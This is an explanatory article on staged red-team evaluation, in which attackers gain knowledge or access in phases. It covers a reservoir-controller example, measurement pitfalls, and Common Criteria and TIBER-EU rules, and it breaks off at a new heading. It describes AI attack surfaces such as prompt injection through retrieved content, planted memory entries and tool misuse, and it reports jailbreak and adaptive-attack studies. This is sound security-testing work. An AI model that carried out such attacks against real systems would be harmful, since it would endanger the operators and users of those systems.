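# Staged Adversarial Evaluation: Testing Systems Against Attackers Who Know More and Can Reach More

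## What staged adversarial evaluation is

Staged adversarial evaluation tests a system's security by attacking it in phases. Each new phase gives the attackers more information about the system, more of the system to attack, or both. The method grew out of conventional computer security, and testers now apply it to AI systems too.

Suppose a water company plans to install a new controller for the gates of a reservoir. Operators send it commands by radio, and it shares a box with a small computer that runs a security camera. Before installation, the company hires a team of attackers and gives them the controller's circuit diagrams, manuals, source code and everything else about it except its secret keys. The team's goal is to open a gate. For six weeks the team may only transmit to the controller from outside the fence, and it fails. The company then starts a second six weeks with the same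 team, documents and goal, but now also lets the team run its own program on the camera computer. The team opens a gate on the ninth day of this second period.

The company has learned that the radio link withstood six weeks of attack by people who had read its code, and that anyone who takes over the camera can reach the gates. It still does not know how hard the camera is to take over, because it gave the testers control of it.

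The attackers are a red team, meaning people or programs engaged to attack a system to find its weaknesses. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, which used it formally as early as the 1960s when modelling the Soviet Union's behaviour, with a blue team representing the United States. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) defines red-teaming by its imitation of a real adversary.

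To imitate an adversary, a team needs a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they know, what they can reach and what they want. In the first phase at the reservoir, the attacker is a person with a transmitter and a leaked set of plans who wants to release water. Published AI exercises often have much vaguer threat models. Among the six that Feffer and colleagues examined, broad aims such as finding "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones.

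Attacker knowledge and the attack surface are the most important parts of the threat model in a staged test. Attacker knowledge is what the red team learns about the system from the people who commission the test, such as its documents, source code or defences. The attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can send input to the system or act on it. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also includes points where an attacker can extract data. The camera computer in the second phase is a foothold, a component that the testers give the red team control of at the start.

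Network security tests routinely give testers a foothold inside the system. NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* describes internal tests in which the testers play a trusted insider or an intruder who has already got past the outer defences. They usually start with an ordinary user's account, sometimes with an administrator's, and try to gain greater privileges.

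A red team also has a budget, which is the time, attempts, money or computing power it may use. NIST points out that real attackers can take whatever time they need, while testers seldom can. A tight budget also changes what a team looks for. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with a time limit kept returning to the same kind of harmful output because it was easy to produce, and left other risks untested. A phase is a period of testing with fixed knowledge, surface, budget and rules, and a change in any of these begins a new phase.

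### Knowledge and surface are separate axes

An attacker who knows more cannot always reach more. At the reservoir, the red team had every document from the first day, but for six weeks it could access only the radio link. An attacker can also have more access than knowledge. NIST describes internal testers who work inside the network but receive only the information that users with similar privileges would have. Combining high or low knowledge with high or low access gives four kinds of attacker.

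| | Can only transmit by radio | Also controls the camera computer |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only what is public | A stranger with a transmitter | A vandal who has hijacked the camera and has no plans of the controller |
| Holds all documents and source code | A former engineer outside the fence | A former engineer who has hijacked the camera |

A defence may stop one of these and fail against another. Existing classifications also separate the axes. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lists an attacker's capabilities and knowledge under separate headings. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs realistic attack tests on large financial firms, allows the people who manage a test to help a red team that is stuck. The Commission calls this help a "leg-up" and divides it into information and access.

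One can even put a rough number on knowledge. Zhang, Zeng and Li (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Practice of System Penetration Testing*, describe an automated attack planner that keeps probabilities for what it has yet to learn about a target machine: its operating system, open ports (numbered channels for network traffic), applications and protections. A yes-or-no fact with probability *p* adds

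−*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

to the planner's total uncertainty, or entropy. With logarithms to base 2, a port that is as likely to be open as shut adds one bit, and a port whose state is certain adds nothing. Suppose a machine has twenty ports of the first kind. Giving the attacker the configuration file removes twenty bits of uncertainty before any attack has begun, while the number of ports the attacker can reach stays exactly the same.

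The usual vocabulary of security testing blurs the difference between what an attacker knows and which parts of the system they can reach, called the surface. Black-box access means using a system only from outside, grey-box access adds partial inside information, and white-box access adds full inside information. These definitions concern knowledge. But Zhang and colleagues describe white-box testing as work conducted from within the target system, and they give grey-box testers a user's credentials, so both terms also imply something about surface. The term "white-box" alone therefore leaves unclear whether a red team could reach anything beyond the system's normal entry point, and a useful test report states knowledge and surface separately.

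The NIST guide uses the terms white hat and black hat to distinguish tests by whether the organisation's own IT staff know that a test is under way. Staff awareness is part of the rules of a phase, but it can still change the result. The European Commission wants its tests kept secret because staff who expect an attack are likely to be more alert than usual.

### Two orders of staging

Some staged tests begin with attackers who know only what an outsider would, then tell them more in later phases. The first phase is meant to show what an ordinary attacker could do, and later phases to show how much of the system's safety depends on attackers' ignorance. If a red team fails to break in for a month, then reads the source code and succeeds two days later, much of the system's safety probably depended on attackers not knowing the code.

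This order is practical when one team does all the work, because testers cannot forget what they have learned. NIST notes that external testing usually comes before internal testing for this reason. Testers who had already seen the network from inside would have knowledge that a real outsider lacks, and the external test would lose validity. But moving from external to internal testing changes both what the team knows and what it can reach. If the team succeeds only in the second phase, that result alone cannot show whether the information or the new position made the difference.

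In the other order, which the reservoir test used, the team starts fully informed and is then given more to attack. The first phase is meant to test whether the design holds against someone who understands it, and the later phases whether the inner barriers hold once an outer one has fallen. HACMS, a US defence research programme on vehicle software, worked this way. According to Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, the red team had the documentation and source code, and in some tests also ran its own code inside the vehicle.

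The case for starting with full documentation is older than computers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use over a long period. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and should do no harm if it fell into enemy hands. He reasoned that many people handle a cipher that serves a whole army, and any of them might lose the codebook in an engagement, even if nobody turned traitor. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle far beyond ciphers. It holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows its design.

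Kerckhoffs held that a good system should not depend on keeping its tables, dictionaries and machines secret. The key was different: it stayed secret, and the correspondents had to be able to change it at will. This is why the water company handed over its source code and kept its keys. A red team that also receives the keys is testing what happens after a theft. The principle doesn't require designers to publish their designs, only to make designs that would stay secure if published. A fully informed first phase tests whether they have done so.

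Documentation also helps make up for testers having less time than attackers. An attacker might spend a year working out how a controller behaves, and a team with six weeks can learn some of the same things by reading the manual. The European Commission applies similar reasoning to leg-ups, or help given to testers, which it allows when they cannot advance on their own, including for lack of time.

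The main argument for starting without documents is realism. Zhang and colleagues rate black-box testing as the closest match to an actual attack, and an owner who wants to know what a stranger could do next week learns little from a team that has studied the system's design. But black-box testers need a lot of time and are more likely to miss faults. Zhang and colleagues say white-box testing is faster and "virtually" eliminates missed vulnerabilities. That last claim is hard to believe, since a team that has all the code still has to notice what is wrong with it.

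Cost is a weaker argument because giving testers more information adds some expenses and saves others. Zhang and colleagues describe white-box testing as expensive, and someone does have to assemble the documents, clear them for release and pay experts to read them. But an uninformed team spends paid hours rediscovering what the owner could have told it at the start. Zhang and colleagues judge grey-box testing more cost-effective than black-box testing and cheaper than white-box testing, and report that banks use it widely. For a small system with good documentation, full disclosure may well be the cheapest option.

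### Phases of access and steps of work

In this field, "phase" can also mean a step in carrying out an assessment, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. NIST recommends a "phased" assessment with planning, execution and post-execution phases. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator, divides an exercise on a generative AI model into four phases: setting up the team and its objectives, writing and entering attack prompts, analysing the outputs, and acting on the findings. Zhang and colleagues use six, from information gathering to a retest after the report.

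These are the working steps of a single exercise. A red team can complete all four of Ofcom's steps without learning anything new from the developer or gaining a new point of entry. In a staged evaluation, what the attacker knows or can reach changes from one phase to the next, and each phase may include its own planning, attack and report. The reservoir test had two phases of access, regardless of how many steps the team took within each.

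Rounds of testing become stages when testers in a later round get more access or a larger budget, such as access to a version of the model without its safety training. Feffer and colleagues found that some AI companies ran one round of red-teaming while others ran several, using early results to decide where to look next. If access and budget stay the same, several rounds amount to one longer test.

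### What counts as the attack surface of an AI system

Sinha and colleagues point out that most AI products consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software. An attacker can try any layer. The obvious one is the prompt, the text a user types. If the system retrieves web pages, e-mails or files, an attacker can hide instructions in them, which is called prompt injection. Tools that the model operates, such as a browser or a payment service, feed their results back to it and also let a misled model do damage. Some systems keep a memory between conversations, where a planted sentence may take effect weeks later. An attacker can also tamper with the training data earlier in the system's life, or try at any time to steal or alter the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The product's logins, databases and servers are also targets,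 as in any other software.

Few red teams have covered that whole range. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on conventional red-teaming. None of the conventional teams reported exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI teams reported scanning or exploiting the ordinary software around the model.

Weights are the only item on the list that belongs to both axes. Reading them adds to an attacker's knowledge by letting the attacker study the model from the inside, and changing them provides a new point of entry. When a developer publishes a model's weights, every attacker can do both, and Sinha and colleagues add that the developer can no longer fix vulnerabilities in the released copies. Testing such a model only through the prompt therefore understates what any attacker can do.

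## How results from different phases can be compared

The water company's red team failed for six weeks with access to the radio alone, then opened a gate nine days after it also got access to the camera computer. The added access may explain the success, but the team also had six weeks of practice by then, and with only one team, luck could have played a part. To interpret a difference between phases, it helps to ask first what the results would be if the attackers were perfect.

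### The best possible attack

Let K stand for the attacker's knowledge, S for the surface they can attack and B for their budget. An attack is a complete plan, including how the attacker will respond to whatever they see along the way. Some plans are out of reach. Nobody can follow a plan that relies on the source code without having the source code, or fit eight weeks of work into six. Write A(K, S, B) for the set of plans that remain, and p(a) for the probability that plan a reaches the goal against a given system. The best achievable success is

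V(K, S, B) = max p(a), taken over all plans a in A(K, S, B).

The probability p(a) has to average over everything the attacker doesn't know. Suppose the gate opens with the four-digit code 7294. The plan "enter 7294" always works, and a stranger could happen to try it. If p(a) were therefore 1 for the stranger, V would be the same whether or not the attacker knew the code. A stranger who considers all 10,000 codes equally likely has a 1 in 10,000 chance with one try and a 3 in 10,000 chance with three, and the chance rises to 1 once somebody reveals the code.

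Now suppose the company gives the attacker more documents, opens another entry point or extends the deadline, and takes nothing away. Every plan that was possible before is still possible, because the attacker can ignore whatever was added. V is the maximum over all possible plans, and adding plans can't lower the maximum, so V cannot fall when K, S or B grows.

This argument ranks two phases only if the attacker in one has at least as much of everything, including knowledge and access, as the attacker in the other. A former engineer outside the fence knows more about the system but can reach less of it than a vandal who has hijacked the camera, and either could be more dangerous. The argument also works only if the system stays the same in both phases, including how alert its staff are.

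A red team measures how often the plan it finds succeeds, and that plan's chance of success is at most V. The gap can be very large. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 AI defences, most of which had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success. Attacks adapted to each defence broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

Giving attackers more knowledge or access cannot make their best possible attack worse. If their measured success falls, either the attack they used was weak, chance affected the result, or the system changed. An attack might be weak because, for example, a team with six weeks spent three of them reading manuals that didn't help, and so did worse than a team that started probing on the first day.

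A rise between phases is harder to interpret than a fall. V may have increased, or it may have stayed the same while the team came closer to reaching it.

### Checking whether the attack was weak

Researchers who study image classifiers have turned this reasoning into routine checks. In their tests, an attacker makes small changes to a picture so that a model mislabels it. The changed picture is called an adversarial example, and the amount of change allowed is the perturbation budget. This budget limits what the attacker may alter, so it is closer to S than to B, despite its name. The number of steps the attacking program may compute belongs to B.

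*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends checking that an attack's success rate rises with the perturbation budget. If the rate ever falls as the budget grows, the attack is probably flawed. With no limit on the change, the rate must reach 100%, since the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Large budgets also make some claims of robustness impossible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by up to 0.5, any picture can become the same plain grey square, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

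Carlini and colleagues apply the same logic to what the attacker knows. White-box attacks include every black-box attack, so they should do better. When they do worse, the cause is usually gradient masking, in which the defence hides the signals a white-box attack relies on. They recommend finding the images that only the black-box attack succeeded on and investigating why the white-box attack failed on them.

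To check whether an attack used enough computing effort, evaluators can double the number of steps and see whether it succeeds more often. If it does, the original attack had not finished, and the first result understated V. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker has the computing power for 100 steps but not 1,000.

They ask for these increases to be strict, but the theory guarantees only that V will not fall, so it can stay level. Two phases that both end at 0%, or both at 100%, pass the test but provide little evidence.

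Carlini and colleagues want each picture counted as broken if any attack broke it, rather than a separate average for each attack. If one attack breaks half the pictures and another breaks the other half, each scores 50%, but an attacker who can use both breaks them all. A staged test can combine results across phases in the same way. Anything the team broke with less access also counts as broken with more, because the better-equipped attacker could have used the same method. The combined figure therefore never falls as access increases, so it cannot show that a later attack was weak, and a report also needs the separate figures for each phase.

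Human red teams need a version of the no-limit test too. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying any new attack on a deliberately insecure model. The water company could give its team a controller with a known hole, or the real controller and its keys. If the team still can't open the gate, something is wrong with the team or the test rig, and its six weeks without success at the fence are very little evidence that the system is secure.

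Passing all these checks doesn't prove that an attack was strong. Carlini and colleagues describe their list as neither necessary nor sufficient, and say there are probably completely ineffective defences that satisfy every item on it.

### An early formal scheme for machine learning

Researchers were varying the attacker systematically before the recent work on language models. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in 2014) sets out a general scheme for testing programs that sort legitimate items from malicious ones. The evaluator states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, works out the best attack under those assumptions, and measures how the classifier performs against it.

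The attacker's knowledge has five parts: the training data, the features the classifier uses, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and any feedback the attacker gets by querying the system. The attacker's capability covers whether they can influence the training data or only the inputs to the finished classifier, how many items they control, and how far they can change each one. The evaluator increases the attack's strength step by step while holding everything else fixed.

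Biggio and colleagues tested eight versions of a spam filter against an attacker who knew the filter completely and could add or disguise a limited number of words in each message. With no attack, the eight performed almost identically. Their performance diverged as the limit rose, and each let all the spam through once the limit reached somewhere between 30 and 50 words. One version, a logistic regression model using 20,000 words as features, performed better than the others at every limit, but a designer who ran only the ordinary accuracy test would have had no reason to choose it.

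Biggio and colleagues' test of an identity check comes closest to changing the attack surface while holding knowledge constant. The system compared a person's face and fingerprint with stored records. At the chosen setting, it accepted 1 impostor in 1,000. The simulated impostors knew whose identity to claim and which traits the system used, but not how it combined the scores. The system accepted 10% of them when they could submit a perfect copy of the victim's face, and about 70% when they could submit a perfect copy of the fingerprint instead. Many people had assumed that an attacker would have to fake both traits. The 70% is probably too high for real forgeries, because the test assumed perfect copies and simulated them by substituting the victim's own scores.

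In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call a plot of performance against attack strength a security evaluation curve, and recommend drawing it under several assumptions about what the attacker knows. They define the best attack as the one that maximises the attacker's objective, given the attacker's knowledge and the allowed changes. This is nearly the same as V, but without a separate term for budget. A curve is more useful than two phases because it shows where performance starts to drop. In an intrusion detector that Biggio and colleagues tested, one setting performed slightly better than the alternative with no attack, but worse once attackers controlled about 1% of the training data. Tests at only 0% and 50% would not have shown how early that happened.

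Biggio and Roli also question the idea of an attacker with no knowledge. Anyone attacking an animal recogniser knows that it learned from pictures of animals and takes pixels as input. An "uninformed" phase therefore needs a list of what the team knew, as an informed one does. Even a fully informed attacker may lack the keys. Carlini and colleagues want keys to be easy to change, as Kerckhoffs did, and also require that an attacker cannot work them out by querying the system.

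### What spoils a comparison

The most common problem in comparing phases is a fix made between them. A company that learns of a vulnerability in the first phase will want to fix it before the second, and usually should, but the second phase then tests a different system. If the attackers' success rate stays the same, their extra access may have helped them as much as the fix hindered them. The company can avoid this by keeping an unfixed copy for the remaining phases. Otherwise, it can repeat the earlier phase's attacks on the fixed version. Operators of online AI services need to take particular care because they can update a model while a test is running.

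Changing the attack surface can also change the system by accident. *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007) proposes measuring a program's attack surface by its methods, channels and data, and treating a larger surface as a sign of a less secure program. But *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that uninstalling security software shrinks the surface without necessarily making anyone safer. This is consistent with the argument about V, because removing a security program removes both an entry point and a defence, whereas in V the system stays the same and only the attacker's reach changes. To test the effect of surface, the company should leave everything installed and change only what the team may touch.

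The team also changes as it works. It opened the gate on the ninth day of the camera phase, which was its 51st day of work overall. The camera may have been decisive, or the team may have nearly worked out the radio protocol and would have succeeded from the fence by day 51 anyway. Statisticians use the term "carry-over effect" when what happens under one condition affects the result under the next.

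Human testers cannot forget what they have learned, so a single team can only move towards more knowledge. Its informed phase always comes after its uninformed phase, when the team is also more practised, and even careful records cannot separate the effect of the added knowledge from the effect of practice. The company can reduce the team's surface again by disconnecting it from the camera computer, but the team will remember what it learned there, so a second spell at the fence would not repeat the first.

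One remedy is to assign separate teams to the conditions at random. Some teams are much better than others, so each condition needs several, which is expensive. A cheaper design starts all the teams at the fence. After six weeks, half of them get the camera and the rest carry on with the radio. Both groups have had the same practice by then, so a difference between them in the second six weeks is better evidence of the camera's effect.

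An automated attacker with no memory avoids carry-over more easily. The testers start each run from the same state, so they can run the informed condition before or after the uninformed one. They have to clear logs and saved files between runs and check that the attacker's training data didn't include the system's documentation. The people operating the attacker still remember earlier runs, and if they adjust its instructions after watching the informed runs, they carry that knowledge into later uninformed runs.

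#### Unequal budgets

Two attacks being compared can have very different numbers of attempts, and the difference is easy to miss. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a language model to give help that its safeguards should prevent. One method varied the settings that control how the model picks its words, generated 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising. It had an attack success rate of 89%. The other added an optimised string of characters to the request, generated one answer, and had a success rate of 31%.

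If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1%, at least one of 392 tries succeeds about 98% of the time. The number of tries could therefore account for much of the reported gap.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment with 100 harmful requests, 49 settings and 49 answers for each combination. A single answer succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly all settings. Yet the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the model's sampling became more random, because more random settings spread the chances of success more evenly across requests. If one request succeeds 40% of the time and another never does, they average 20%, and 49 tries will succeed on only the first. If both succeed 20% of the time, the average is the same, but 49 tries will almost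 certainly succeed on both.

In another run, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 plain requests up to 50 times each, with the model's sampling set to be very random. Counting the best try for each request, they got a success rate of 83% on a small Llama 2 model. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model reached 88%, also counting the best of about 50 tries. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the earlier study used a different program to judge success, but repeating a plain request clearly often works without a jailbreak.

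For results to be comparable, each phase needs the same number of attempts and the same rule for judging whether a set of attempts succeeded. If the attackers are people, the company must also decide whether reading time counts toward the phase's time limit. Counting it leaves a team given 2,000 pages with less time to attack, while excluding it gives that team a longer phase. Either choice can be sensible, provided the report states it.

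### Separating knowledge from surface

To separate the effect of documents from the effect of a foothold, evaluators need to test all four combinations of knowledge and surface. Suppose the water company has an automated attacker with no memory, a frozen copy of the controller, and the same budget for every run. The company runs the attacker 100 times in each combination and counts how often a gate opens. These numbers are invented.

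| | Radio only | Radio and camera foothold | Effect of the foothold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 4% | 20% | +16 points |
| Informed | 10% | 56% | +46 points |
| Effect of information | +6 points | +36 points | |

A company that ran only the two extreme conditions would see the attacker's success rate rise from 4% to 56%, and might credit the whole 52-point gain to the documents or to the camera. The full table shows that the effect of each depends on the other. Having the documents adds 6 points for an attacker at the fence and 36 for one who controls the camera. Control of the camera adds 16 points for an attacker without the documents and 46 for one who has them.

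The two smaller effects, 6 and 16, add up to 22 points. The other 30 points appear only when the attacker has both, an effect statisticians call an interaction. It could arise here because the source code shows how the camera computer communicates with the gate controller, and that information is of little use to an attacker who can't reach the connection between them.

Because knowledge and surface interact, the share of the 52 points due to knowledge depends on which is added first. Adding the documents first credits them with 6 points, while adding them after the foothold credits them with 36. Averaging the two orders gives 21 points for knowledge and 31 for surface, but this is only a convention for dividing the credit. The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. In ratios, it is small, because the documents multiply success by 2.5 without the foothold and by 2.8 with it.

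The company also has to decide what to fix. Against an informed attacker, isolating the camera would cut the success rate from 56% to 10%, while keeping the documents secret would cut it to 20%. Isolation looks better, and it would still work if someone leaked a manual.

Even 100 runs per condition leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% margin on the 6-point effect is about 7 points either way, so the company can't rule out that documents give no help at the fence. The 36-point effect has a margin of about 12 points, so it is well above zero. Most real exercises have only one human team per condition, which is too few to calculate such margins from the results.

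### Choosing what to measure

The success rate at a fixed budget is the simplest measure, and it suits the argument about V directly. It needs a consistent definition of success. A gate is open or shut, but someone has to judge whether a model's answer is harmful, and the judge makes mistakes. If the true success rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes caught) × α + (share of failures wrongly passed) × (1 − α).

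In one example, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if it labels 90% of successes and 30% of failures as successes on the first system, against 76% and 16% on the second. The same thing could happen between phases if informed attackers elicit a different style of answer. Testers can check by having people grade a sample from each phase.

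The attackers' goals must also be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from a published study and found that some were innocuous, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers these requests will answer them in every phase. If 40% of the goals are like this, the measured success rate will be at least 40% however little access the attackers have, which leaves less room for a difference between phases to appear.

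The time or cost of the first success gives information that the success rate omits. If teams always get in under both conditions, both success rates are 100%, but it still matters whether they needed nine days or nine hours. Carlini and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluations of attacks with no perturbation limit report how much each picture had to change, since the success rate should always be 100%. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, can also draw on the attacker's cost.

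If the attackers don't break the system during a phase, that phase has no time of first success. Its result is a censored observation, as in a medical study that ends while a patient is still alive. The radio phase at the reservoir, for example, showed only that the team needed more than 42 days. Leaving such a phase out would discard the best evidence in the system's favour, and recording its time as "never" would claim more than the test showed.

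Suppose five teams attack for up to 42 days each. Three succeed, on days 9, 15 and 30, and two fail. Averaging only the successes gives 18 days, which makes the system look weaker than it is. Counting the two failures as 42 days gives an average of 27.6 days, which is a minimum because both teams would have needed longer. The median is 30 days however much longer the other two teams would have taken, so it is often the safer summary. Dividing the total attack time by the number of successes gives 138 team-days for three breaks, or one every 46 days. That rate is valid only if a team is as likely to succeed on its first day as on its fortieth, which is doubtful because teams learn.

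Flaw counts are a poor way to compare phases, though they help in planning repairs. A team reading source code may list 30 weaknesses that nobody could exploit from outside, while a team without inside access finds a single one that lets it break in. Counts also depend on when a team stops looking and on whether it reports one faulty routine used in five places as one flaw or five. Severity ratings help, but adding them up doesn't, because there is no reason to think two "medium" flaws equal one "high". It is usually better to report the most damaging result the team achieved in each phase, then list the flaws that led to it.

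### When no attempt succeeds

Suppose 60 attempts all fail. The measured success rate is zero, but the true rate *p* could be higher. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

With 0 successes in 60 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 4.9%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no successes in 60 attempts would be less than 5%. A quick approximation of the bound is 3 divided by the number of attempts, which here gives 5%. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 attempts without a success.

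The bound applies to a single attempt. If each attempt has a 4.9% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A system that stopped all 60 attempts could therefore still be almost certain to fail against a persistent attacker.

Red-team attempts are also rarely independent. One team tends to produce many variations on a few ideas, and if an idea is wrong, all its variations fail. In the extreme case, 60 attempts made up of 20 versions of each of three ideas count as only three independent trials. The upper bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. For most exercises, the bound falls between 4.9% and 63%, and the number of attempts alone isn't enough to determine where. Attackers also learn from their failures, so the sixtieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first.

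The attempts are also not a random sample of what real attackers will do. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails one time in a billion. A determined attacker, who doesn't sample at random, may go straight to that one failure. The 4.9% bound therefore applies only to further attempts of the same sort by the same sort of attacker, and V could be far higher. A report of zero successes should at least state how many teams took part and how many distinct approaches they tried.

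## How established security testing rules stage access

A red team's failure to defeat a system's security means little unless readers know what information the team had, what it could access and how much time it was given. Organisations that commission many tests write rules that set these conditions in advance. Three well-developed sets of rules cover security certification of IT products, simulated attacks on European banks, and cyber tests of American weapons.

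### Certifying products under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A developer hands the product and its documentation to an evaluator, and a national authority confirms or rejects the evaluator's verdict. Evaluators follow the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

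Part of their work is a vulnerability assessment, in which the evaluator looks for possible weaknesses, judges whether an attacker of a given strength could use them, and then tries the attacks. The standard sets five levels for this assessment.

| Level | Attacker the product must resist | What the evaluator works from |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | Public information and the user manuals |
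| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | The same, plus the design and a description of the interfaces |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | The same, plus source code or its hardware equivalent |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | The same as AVA_VAN.3, searched more methodically |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | The same as AVA_VAN.4, tested against a stronger attacker |

The attacker in this table is hypothetical, and the real person doing the evaluation usually knows far more. The attacker is the same at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, but the evaluator has more documents to read at AVA_VAN.2. These help the evaluator find weaknesses quickly, but they don't mean the product must withstand everyone who has read them.

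Under the Common Criteria methodology, evaluators also note suspected vulnerabilities while they check the design and manuals for other purposes. They later test these suspicions by acting as an attacker of the required strength.

#### The attack-potential calculation

Strength here means attack potential, a score for how much an attack requires of the attacker. The evaluator scores the attack on five factors and adds up the points. The methodology gives this calculation as an example of how to rate attackers. The values below come from its 2017 edition, and the calculation is not on the Common Criteria list of main changes for 2022.

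| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
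| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

Restricted knowledge is what a developer shares with other firms under a confidentiality agreement. Sensitive knowledge stays within particular teams at the developer, and only a few named people hold critical knowledge. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many copies they need. If the product's surroundings prevent the necessary access, the attack doesn't count.

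The total shows which attackers the product can resist.

| Points the attack needs | Strongest attacker the product resists | Highest level it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | None | None |
| 10–13 | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

Suppose the water company's gate controller goes through this process. An evaluator with the source code takes two days to find a sequence of radio messages that opens a gate. The evaluator then estimates what an outsider would need to carry out the attack: three weeks (4 points), expert knowledge of radio protocols (6), a message specification that the manufacturer gives only to its installers (3), a few hours near the fence (1) and ordinary equipment (0). The total is 14, so the controller passes AVA_VAN.3 and fails AVA_VAN.4.

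An attacker could also do without the specification and spend three months working out the message format. That route costs 10 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 17 points. Attackers can choose, so the cheaper route decides the rating. In general, it is

rating = min (time + expertise + knowledge + window + equipment), taken over all the routes the evaluator finds.

If an installer then posts the specification online, the easier route drops from 14 points to 11, and the controller fails AVA_VAN.3 even though its code has not changed.

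The calculation lets evaluators use one well-informed test to estimate how hard an attack would be for someone who knows less. The evaluator reads everything the level provides, finds the attack, and then adds points for whatever an outsider would have had to learn. This takes much less work than running a separate phase for each kind of attacker. But the evaluator makes the estimate after finding the attack, and it is hard to judge how long a problem would have taken to solve once you know the solution. Adding the points also assumes that each factor contributes the same difficulty whatever the others are, but in the four-way comparison of documents and a camera foothold, the documents were far more useful to an attacker who also had the foothold.

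Kerckhoffs would have objected to the knowledge points, because they could let a product earn a certificate mainly for having a secret design. An attack that needs critical knowledge scores 11 points before the evaluator counts anything else, which is enough to pass AVA_VAN.2. A cautious buyer can ask for the score breakdown and set the knowledge points to zero. For the gate controller, this gives 11 points, the same as the leak.

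A certified product can also have known weaknesses. FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency that takes part in the Common Criteria, explains that an AVA_VAN.2 assessment covers Basic attackers and doesn't consider attacks that need Moderate or higher potential. The evaluator is only required to report remaining weaknesses in the category just above Basic.

### Attacking banks while they are running

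European bank tests look much more like real attacks. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out how to test a financial firm's people, procedures and technology together, on the live systems that serve its customers. TIBER stands for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming.

Authorities can adopt the TIBER-EU framework voluntarily, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes similar tests compulsory for many large banks, clearing houses and exchanges. The European Commission modelled the detailed DORA rules on TIBER-EU and calls these tests threat-led penetration testing. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), significant institutions must undergo a test at least every three years.

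Most of the firm's staff don't know about the test. A small control team inside the firm runs it, and test managers from the authority oversee it. The firm's defenders, called the blue team, find out only when the attack is over. Testing live systems gives realistic results but can crash a service or damage customers' data, so the control team must assess these risks beforehand and can suspend the attack.

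#### Intelligence before the attack

The attackers start with intelligence from an outside provider, which spends about four weeks studying the firm and the criminals or states that might target it. Under the European Commission rules, the provider's report covers leaked staff passwords, vulnerable software, revealing posts by employees, information for sale on the dark web and, where relevant, ways into the buildings.

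The provider turns this material into attack scenarios, and the head of the control team chooses at least three. One of them may involve a threat that nobody has yet seen. Together, the scenarios must include attempts to interrupt a service, to corrupt data and to steal confidential information. Each scenario has "flags", which are targets in the firm's important systems that the red team tries to reach.

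The firm may also give the testers inside information, such as how a payment system works. This helps make up for the testers having less time than real attackers and having to obey the law. The ECB says experience shows that firms that share more relevant information gain more from the test, but the information should be something an advanced attacker with more time could have obtained. By contrast, Common Criteria evaluators rate an attack as harder if it requires such knowledge.

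#### When the red team gets stuck

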